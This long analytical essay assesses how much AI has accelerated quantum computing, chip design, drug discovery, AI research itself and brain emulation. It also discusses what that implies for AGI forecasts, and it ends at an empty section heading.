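*ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026) describes how QuEra let Claude experiment on a test laser. Engineers deliberately caused faults, and Claude changed the settings and watched the results, sometimes alone overnight. The engineers then turned its solutions into an ordinary control program, which restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials, usually in under six seconds. Claude also found the settings for a laser of a different wavelength in one night, a job that can take weeks. The work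 covered one part of the machine, on a test bench, and QuEra has not yet used the repair program on its live processors, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*.

AI has also helped with quantum error correction. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026) reports that a neural-network decoder cut error rates by up to 17 times compared with existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster. IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?* describes a search guided by language models that found 465 candidate codes, though engineers still have to find out which are worth building.

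Nobody has run the circuits from the October study on a quantum computer. Some smaller AI-designed circuits for simulating molecules have run on commercial machines, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers*. But a large, reliable quantum computer still doesn't exist, and Quantinuum's Apollo machine isn't due until 2029.

### Chip design

Chip designers do most of their work on computers, then wait for a factory to make the chip. One of their jobs is floorplanning, or deciding where on the chip to put large blocks such as memory. In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that an AI system could do this in under six hours, producing layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months. Google has used the system, now called AlphaChip, on several generations of its TPU chips. For Trillium, announced in 2024, Google says AlphaChip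 placed 25 blocks with 6.2% less wiring than human experts needed.

Other chip researchers disputed the *Nature* results. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that older techniques and a commercial tool often did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the stage in which the system learns from earlier chips, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum to the paper in 2024. Google's use of AlphaChip in its TPUs is good evidence that the method works, but outsiders can't check whether it beats the best commercial tools on those chips, because the designs are secret.

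Even a perfect floorplanner would save only part of the time it takes to produce a chip. If a chip takes 30 months to develop and floorplanning takes three of them, doing it instantly would shorten development by a tenth. Manufacturing the chip can then take up to 26 weeks, according to a 2021 estimate from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group.

A kernel is a small program that tells a chip how to do a calculation, such as multiplying matrices. A faster kernel can be used straight away, without manufacturing a new chip. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, but Google had to make the chip before it could use the circuit.

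### Medicine

AlphaFold has sped up an early step in drug research. Working out a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. But Exame's *Computação quântica, criptografia e medicamentos* (2026) notes that AlphaFold 3's structures are static, whereas real molecules move, and that some of its predictions are wrong.

The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. The company says it had a candidate within 18 months and began testing it in people within 30. In a later trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose could then breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. These results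 are encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Even with only 12 weeks of treatment per patient, it took about two years to get from the first patient's first dose to publication, in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

Other drugs have had mixed results. In December 2025 Takeda reported success in two late-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. Its designers used physical simulation as well as machine learning, so it's debatable whether AI designed it. In May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, because longer-term data didn't confirm the early signs of benefit.

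A 2024 review in *Drug Discovery Today* found that AI-discovered drugs succeeded in 21 of 24 phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but in only 4 of 10 phase 2 trials, which look for signs that a drug works. The phase 1 rate is well above the industry's usual rate, while the phase 2 rate is about average. With so few trials the evidence is weak, but it suggests that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will work.

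Suppose a conventional drug takes five years to reach its first trial and eight more to get through trials and approval. If AI halves the time to the first trial, the total falls from 13 years to 10.5, or by about a fifth. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

AI can help patients much sooner when it finds a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI, using its AI tools, suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, and US regulators authorised it for emergency use that November. Doctors already knew a lot about the drug's safety, so researchers could skip much of the usual testing.

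### Thinking and testing

The order of the four fields is roughly what Jones's model predicts, but the amount of physical work doesn't explain everything. QuEra's laser is laboratory equipment, yet AI was very good at learning to repair it. The estimates of how many physical qubits are needed come from theory, yet people did nearly all the work of reducing them.

Yudkowsky suggests a different dividing line. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would explain the laser result, because Claude could change a setting and soon see whether it had helped. His idea also fits kernels, which a programmer can time on a real chip, and the quantum circuits that a computer can check in seconds or minutes. A drug trial is a good test too, but a single result can take years.

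Physical work often makes testing slow, so the two explanations usually lead to the same conclusion. They lead to different conclusions about quick experiments and about thinking that is hard to check. For example, mathematicians don't need a laboratory to understand the Riemann proof, but they can't use Lean to check whether an explanation of it is good.

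## Does AI speed up its own development more than that of other fields?

AI research is mostly programming, and its experiments run on chips instead of in laboratories. If AI helps most where people can test ideas quickly and without physical work, it should help AI researchers a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* points out that AI's strongest areas, such as coding and mathematics, have much in common with AI research.

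AI companies can also use their own improvements straight away. A drug company with a better drug has to convince regulators and doctors before anyone benefits, but an AI company can give a new model to its researchers as soon as the model is trained. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models in October 2026.

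Software improvements can be very cheap. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up, in 82 steps. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that making the training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. At that rate, the whole speed-up would have cost less than $900,000 in labour, while developing a single new chip costs tens of millions. But the estimate is very uncertain, and a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

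### The software feedback loop

A company can use AI to improve AI without buying more chips. Its researchers use their best model to look for better algorithms, then use those algorithms to train a new model on the same chips. The new model is either more capable, which makes it a better researcher, or needs less compute to run, which lets the company run more copies of it. Either way, it finds further improvements. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this software feedback loop could produce extremely fast progress if AI could do all the work of AI research.

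The loop speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. In the idea production function, a technology A grows at the rate α · S^λ · A^(−β), where S is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort adds and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If AI does all the research, effort depends on how good the AI is, so A takes the place of S:

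growth rate of A = α · A^λ · A^(−β) = α · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth gets faster as AI improves. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of effort.

In the earlier example, λ and β were both 0.5, so r was exactly 1 and every doubling would take equally long. Suppose β stays at 0.5 but λ is either 0.35 (r = 0.7) or 0.75 (r = 1.5), and the first doubling takes a year in both cases:

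| Doubling | AI's level afterwards | Months taken if r = 0.7 | Months taken if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 4 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| 3rd | 8 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| 5th | 32 | 18.2 | 6.0 |
| 8th | 256 | 24.8 | 3.6 |

With r at 0.7, the first five doublings take about 75 months. With r at 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about the same time. That can't happen, so r would eventually have to fall, perhaps because researchers were getting close to the best possible algorithms. The formula shows whether the loop speeds up at first, but not how far it goes.

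The loop still matters when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 100, growth jumps about fivefold (100^0.35), then slows gradually. By the formula, the software would have to become about 46,000 times better before growth fell back to its old rate.

### Is r above 1?

Eth and Davidson looked at evidence on how much research effort has improved AI algorithms, and concluded that the feedback loop of AI helping to improve AI could overcome diminishing returns.

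A rough calculation shows why it is hard to be sure. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, which is about 1.66 doublings of efficiency a year. Dividing this by the yearly doublings of research effort gives r:

| Growth in research effort per year (illustrative) | r |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.66 |
| 3-fold | 1.05 |
| 4-fold | 0.83 |

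Which row is right depends on what counts as effort, and much of the disagreement about r is about compute. The number of AI researchers has probably grown much less than fourfold a year, which would put r above 1. But training compute has grown more than fourfold a year. If the compute used for experiments has grown as fast, and counts as part of the effort, r is below 1. All three figures may be too low, because efficiency leaves out algorithms that give models new abilities, such as the methods that taught them to reason.

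### Are chips the bottleneck?

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. It quotes a researcher who works on Google DeepMind's Gemini models and guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme about five times faster. AI systems that do research also need chips, so running each copy leaves less compute for experiments. The magazine concludes that a company shouldn't run any copies until their ideas are better than those of its best people.

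That conclusion seems too strong. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. People at OpenAI still supply most of the key ideas, so the agents must be worth their compute for other reasons, such as writing the code for an experiment sooner.

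But the shortage of compute could still greatly limit the loop, depending on how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Suppose the Gemini researcher's guess is right. If research speed is a geometric average of researchers and compute, weighted to fit the guess, a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips would make research four times as fast. If it is a harmonic average, they would make it only 12% faster.

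OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. The researchers therefore seem to value compute somewhat more than colleagues. If we fit either kind of average to these answers, the agents add about 25% to a team's output. We can't tell from these answers which average is right, because the two differ mainly when one input becomes much larger than the other.

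METR has compared AI and human researchers more directly, by measuring labour, compute and the cost of running the AI in dollars. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up an already highly optimised version of the NanoGPT training. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. People were better value once the budget passed a threshold of no more than $3,300. Companies have released much stronger models since then.

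One reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms let researchers run each experiment with less compute. With the compute that trained one NanoGPT model in 2024, researchers can now train 33. This helps less if the important experiments have to grow with the best models. A company that needs to know whether an idea works at full scale may have to test it near full scale, and then the saved compute goes into larger experiments instead of more of them.

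Another reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. The speedrun's contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so an AI system that could recognise bad ideas in advance would save labour and compute. But OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at choosing between ideas.

Training a new model from scratch takes months, which is another obstacle no matter how much compute a company has. Eth and Davidson found possible workarounds for both this and the cost of experiments. They think a runaway loop is possible despite these obstacles, which is weaker than saying it is likely.

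### How much of AI research can AI do?

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models' time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that these double about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that uncertainty about how long people take hardly affects the doubling time, though the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

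These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has published how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over. The success rates vary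 by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

By OpenAI's figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, compared with 27 hours by METR's estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even bigger gap at a success rate of 80%. Agents reach that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. An expert who knows the work well may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers take, which could explain most of the difference between two hours and 27 hours but isn't enough to explain the larger gap that Naam finds.

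It's unclear which success rate matters more. An agent that fails half the time is still very useful if a researcher can spot the failures quickly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, that is often difficult at OpenAI, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

### Has AI research become faster?

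AI companies' staff give the largest estimates of the speed-up. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model guessed that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In a March survey of 130 employees about an earlier model, the median estimate was four times, according to The Decoder. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

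People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful today's models are, but it is still a good reason to distrust the polls. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be worth as much to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast.

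Because of bottlenecks, a company's progress also speeds up less than its programmers do. The best estimate for a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks with access to internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the change didn't come from faster growth in training compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have been improving its models about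 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence, because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic was also catching up with the leading companies for part of that time, which may be easier than advancing the frontier.

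The index measures well-specified tasks, and METR warned that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and is unsure whether the faster progress extends to other work.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's version of the index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's longer-run estimate of 14. That is only 17% faster, close to the 25% implied by what OpenAI's researchers would trade for their agents. The two indexes aren't quite comparable, but together the companies' results suggest that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.2 to 2, far less than staff report.

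### Slower loops through chips

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on the software loop, distinguishes three loops by which AI could improve itself. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, AI designs better chips, which run better AI. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and the other things needed to make chips, so AI has more chips to run on.

These loops run at very different speeds. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A new chip takes two to three years to develop, so one started that July would probably not be ready before 2028. Factories also take years to build, and they need equipment, electricity and construction workers.

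The chip loops therefore depend on other fields keeping up. Better chip designs don't help much if manufacturers can't make the memory to go with them, and more factories don't help if there isn't enough power for new data centres. AI could eventually speed up all of this work, but much of it is physical. Inference Magazine expects the pace of experiments to be the main limit in both chip research and robotics.

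AI progress has so far relied heavily on growing supplies of chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms triple what each unit of compute can do, which together equal a 12-fold annual increase in compute. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about 2.3 times as fast as they do now to maintain that rate (3^2.3 is about 12).

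Anthropic may already be improving its software faster than that. If its benchmark scores follow the combined 12-fold figure and compute has kept growing fourfold, doubling the overall pace would require software to progress about 3.3 times as fast as before. But its researchers had more and more chips to experiment on, and might not have made that progress with a fixed supply.

### AI's gain compared with other fields'

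AI has probably sped up its own development more than it has sped up medicine or the building of quantum computers. In the earlier example of a drug that takes 13 years to reach patients, halving the time to the first trial makes the whole process 1.24 times as fast. If AI research continued at twice its old pace, ten years would bring 20 years' worth of AI progress but only about 12 years' worth of new drugs. At OpenAI's lower figure of 1.17 times, AI research would have sped up no more than drug development does in this example, and AI would stay ahead mainly because it was already improving faster.

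AI may well have sped up mathematics more than AI research. It seems to have brought some proofs forward by years or decades, and the companies' figures show no sign of a change that large in AI itself. But a better training method can improve the model that looks for the next method, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would do little to help AI prove other theorems.

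## Could brain emulation or enhanced human intelligence arrive before AGI?

Engineers might copy a human brain into a computer, or doctors might find ways to make people more intelligent. Both would be alternatives to AGI as routes to greater intelligence, but AI could speed up both.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. The model has to work as the brain works, not just give similar answers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might copy the writer's style very well, but it would probably make something up if you asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it was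 missing.

Sandberg and Bostrom list three requirements:

- **Scanning.** The images must cover the whole brain and show its thinnest fibres, which are about 50 nanometres across.
- **Interpretation.** Software has to turn the images into a model by tracing each neuron, finding its connections (synapses) and estimating how they behave.
- **Simulation.** A computer has to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

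They expected computers to keep improving because so many people buy them for other purposes. Few people outside brain emulation needed to scan large amounts of brain tissue, so progress in scanning was much harder to forecast.

### Hanson's case for emulation first

The economist Robin Hanson asked in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) what would happen if brain emulations arrived before human-level AI. He later argued that they probably would arrive first.

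Hanson's argument starts from the premise that people can emulate a brain without understanding intelligence. He compares it to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. For a brain, it should be enough to know how each type of cell responds to its inputs.

He also thinks the necessary technologies are within reach. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book on emulations, they are computers and brain scanners that are both fast and cheap, along with good models of brain cells, and all three should be available later this century.

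AI progress, by contrast, seemed very slow to Hanson. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come toward human ability in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson didn't expect a shortcut, because he thinks the mind relies on a vast store of tricks rather than a few general algorithms. His book *The Age of Em* assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive.

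Hanson's premise about AI's speed has held up very badly. AI now often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He may still be right about the store of tricks, but programmers didn't have to write them all down, because a neural network can learn many of them from human text. His premises about emulation have held up better, though nobody has yet convincingly emulated even a worm.

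### Bostrom's argument about partial progress

Bostrom had another reason to doubt that emulation would come first. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that people trying to emulate a brain would learn things that AI developers could use. Suppose neuroscientists discovered how the brain learns so much from so few examples. A developer could use the same method in an AI system without copying anybody's brain. Emulation needs every important part of the brain to work, while an AI developer may need only one or two good ideas from it. Bostrom called the result neuromorphic AI. (It could run on ordinary GPUs, so it doesn't depend on neuromorphic chips.)

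Hanson doubts that looking at brain circuits would help AI much. In *Researcher returns diminish*, he compares it to learning to program by reading other people's tangled code. He was discussing a world that already had emulations to experiment on, so developers should learn even less from a wiring map alone.

So far, AI is overtaking emulation mostly without help from brain maps. Artificial neural networks took their basic idea from neurons, but ChatGPT came out in 2022, two years before scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with AI assistance, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. This estimate is very rough, but it suggests that Bostrom's effect is small at current funding levels.

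### Mapping a fly and a speck of mouse brain

A connectome is a map of every neuron and connection in a nervous system. The largest complete one is the male fruit fly's, published in September 2026 by the Janelia Research Campus, Google and others. It covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year, repeatedly scanning the surface of each piece and shaving off a very thin layer.

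AI did most of the tracing. One model filled in the small gaps where the pieces met, and another followed each neuron through the images, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. These models sometimes split one neuron into several or merge two into one, so people still have to check the results. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches.

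Detailed maps of the mouse brain still cover only a tiny part of it. In April 2025, after seven years of work, a team of more than 150 scientists published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that the map contains 523 million synapses and takes up 1.6 petabytes. Images of a human brain at the same resolution would need about 1.2 million times as much storage. The team also recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what the cells did with how they were connected.

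### The cost of a mouse or human map

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, and that nearly all the money would go on proofreading. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that judges whether a proposed join between two fragments would look like a real neuron. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Applied to the Wellcome figures, that gives:

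| Mouse connectome | Imaging | Proofreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate | $200–300 million | $7–21 billion | $7.2–21.3 billion |
| With 80 times less proofreading | $200–300 million | $88–263 million | $288–563 million |
| With free proofreading | $200–300 million | $0 | $200–300 million |

An 80-fold improvement in proofreading therefore makes the whole project about 25 to 38 times cheaper, and after that even perfect AI proofreading would save less than half of the remaining cost. This is the same kind of bottleneck as in Jones's model of research. The saving depends on the Wellcome figures, which work out at $100 to $300 of proofreading per neuron. Schons puts the present cost for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron. At that rate, proofreading would still cost nearly $900 million after the 80-fold cut.

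The Wellcome plan for imaging a mouse brain has 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so at that rate it would take about 240,000 microscope-years, or 240 years with a thousand microscopes.

Expansion microscopy could be much faster. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about 20 times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. They can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't identify. The 2026 memo estimates that an optimised version would need about 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion. However, nobody has yet combined the fastest microscopes with this way of preparing tissue. Schons puts the first human map at about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

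The cost of mapping each neuron gives another rough forecast. It has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals, halving roughly every five years. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require about one cent per neuron, which would take nearly 70 more years at that rate. But AI tracing should make the cost fall much faster, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows it heading towards $1 by 2030.

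### Recording what neurons do

A wiring map shows which neurons are connected but not exactly how they behave. To find out, researchers have to record living neurons, and they have never captured every signal from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In worms, which have only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half of them for a few minutes, according to Schons. The worm has to be held still because software can't track its neurons well when it moves.

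The best recordings in mice capture about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, and a human brain 17.2 trillion. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If that growth continues, recordings will reach the rate needed for mice, 700 times today's, in about 40 years, and the rate needed for humans in about 85.

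Researchers hope to avoid this by working out a neuron's behaviour from its shape, its connections and the proteins in it. If that works for flies and fish, researchers may not need to record a whole human brain. Nobody knows yet how much detail an emulation requires. Sandberg and Bostrom made answering that question an early milestone in 2008, and the 2025 report still lists it as unresolved.

Learning is harder to model than moment-to-moment activity. Synapses change over minutes, hours and days, but the methods that show them in detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same synapse twice. A model with fixed synapses might behave normally for a few minutes but couldn't form new memories.

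### Virtual flies and brain-sized simulations

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. According to Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain model uses the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons, but the neurons are highly simplified and can't learn. Signals from a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body determine actions such as turning or grooming, and separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The fly's vision has little effect on what it does. The project is a useful demonstration that a brain map can control a body, but it is still far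 from an uploaded fly.

Larger simulations are based on much less biological data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. So computers can already simulate roughly the right number of neurons, but nobody has the data to model a human brain accurately.

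Schons thinks a good emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. He tentatively expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. The human emulation would probably be a generic brain built from many people's data, without anybody's memories.

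### Embryo selection and brain implants

Embryo selection means testing the DNA of several embryos made by IVF and implanting the one with the best predicted traits. For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected gain is roughly

gain = i × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic test predicts, and i is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average one. For ten embryos, i is about 1.54. The formula divides by two because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. Choosing the best of ten gains about 3.6 points if the test predicts 5% of the variation, and would gain 11.5 if it predicted 50%. Both figures assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth. Genetic tests also usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

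A gain of a few IQ points wouldn't make much difference to the pace of research unless a great many parents used embryo selection. The children would also have to grow up, and one from an embryo chosen in 2027 wouldn't be 25 until about 2053.

Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals into it, could help adults sooner. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, said in September 2025 that 12 people with severe paralysis had received its implant, which lets them control a computer by thinking. That is very valuable to someone who can't move their hands. But a healthy person can already use a keyboard and read a screen without brain surgery, so an implant would have to do much more to make them a better scientist. Implanted electrode arrays usually record up to about 1,000 neurons, and recording from more means pushing more threads into the brain and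 damaging more tissue.

### Which is likely to come first?

AGI looks much more likely than human brain emulation to arrive first. The 2026 memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, while Schons's date for emulation is more than 20 years away and could easily be delayed. By the loosest definitions, AGI already exists.

Emulation could still arrive before AGI if AI progress stalled for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that emulation has different bottlenecks, so a slowdown in AI might not delay it as much. A huge increase in funding would also help. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and the field has never had funding close to what AI companies spend.

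Even if brain emulation arrived before AGI, it might have little effect at first because the hardware for each emulated worker would be so expensive. The memo estimates that running one emulation at normal human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 GPUs. At the 2023 price of $30,000 each, those would cost $300 million to $1.2 billion.

AGI might also finish brain emulation quickly. According to the memo, it could take over the proofreading and design better experiments, but people would still have to prepare and scan the tissue. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. The team would want to test the whole process on mice first, since scanning destroys the brain and a missing measurement could ruin the result. The memo estimates that emulation would take at least about six months after AGI arrives, and more realistically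 over a year.

Schons doubts that AI's gains will carry through a project with dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032, with 16 years of work left before an emulation in 2048. If AGI makes that work ten times as fast, the emulation arrives in 2033 or 2034. If AGI only doubles the pace, as in the earlier example of drug development, it arrives in 2040. In both cases emulation comes after AGI, but sooner than it would have without AGI. Embryo selection would speed up much less, because AGI might improve the genetic test but the children would still take about 20 years to grow up.

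## How should these dynamics change forecasts of when AGI arrives?

Many forecasters estimate how much compute AGI will need and then work out when developers will have that much. They usually assume the compute will come from conventional chips, which steadily improve and which companies buy in growing numbers. A new computing paradigm could bring the date forward, but only if it is ready before AGI would otherwise arrive and adds a lot to the compute companies already have.

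### Forecasts based on the brain

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain does about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and human-level AI to come with them. Supercomputers did reach it in time, but human-level AI didn't follow. By 1999 Moravec had already moved his date for human-level AI to 2040, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group called the AI Futures Project.

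Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy used a more careful version of the method, known as biological anchors. Cotra estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain, and how many examples it would take to train a network of that size. Together these gave the compute needed. The report then worked out when somebody could afford it, and the median answer was 2050. (The milestone was AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which isn't quite the same as AGI.)

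Cotra's forecast date depended heavily on three growth rates. She assumed that the price of a calculation would halve about every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest training run would double about every two years after 2025, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together, these rates imply that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows about 2.5-fold a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that it has actually grown about 12-fold a year, which would give developers ten years of Cotra's projected progress in under four.

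Cotra was nearly right about chips. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, which means 1.32 times as much computation per dollar each year, and Epoch AI's recent figure is 1.49. Her big errors were about spending and algorithms. She expected training costs to grow about 1.4-fold a year, but they have grown 3.5-fold. She also expected better algorithms to multiply the value of each unit of compute by about 1.3 a year, but they have tripled it every year.

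### Yudkowsky's objection

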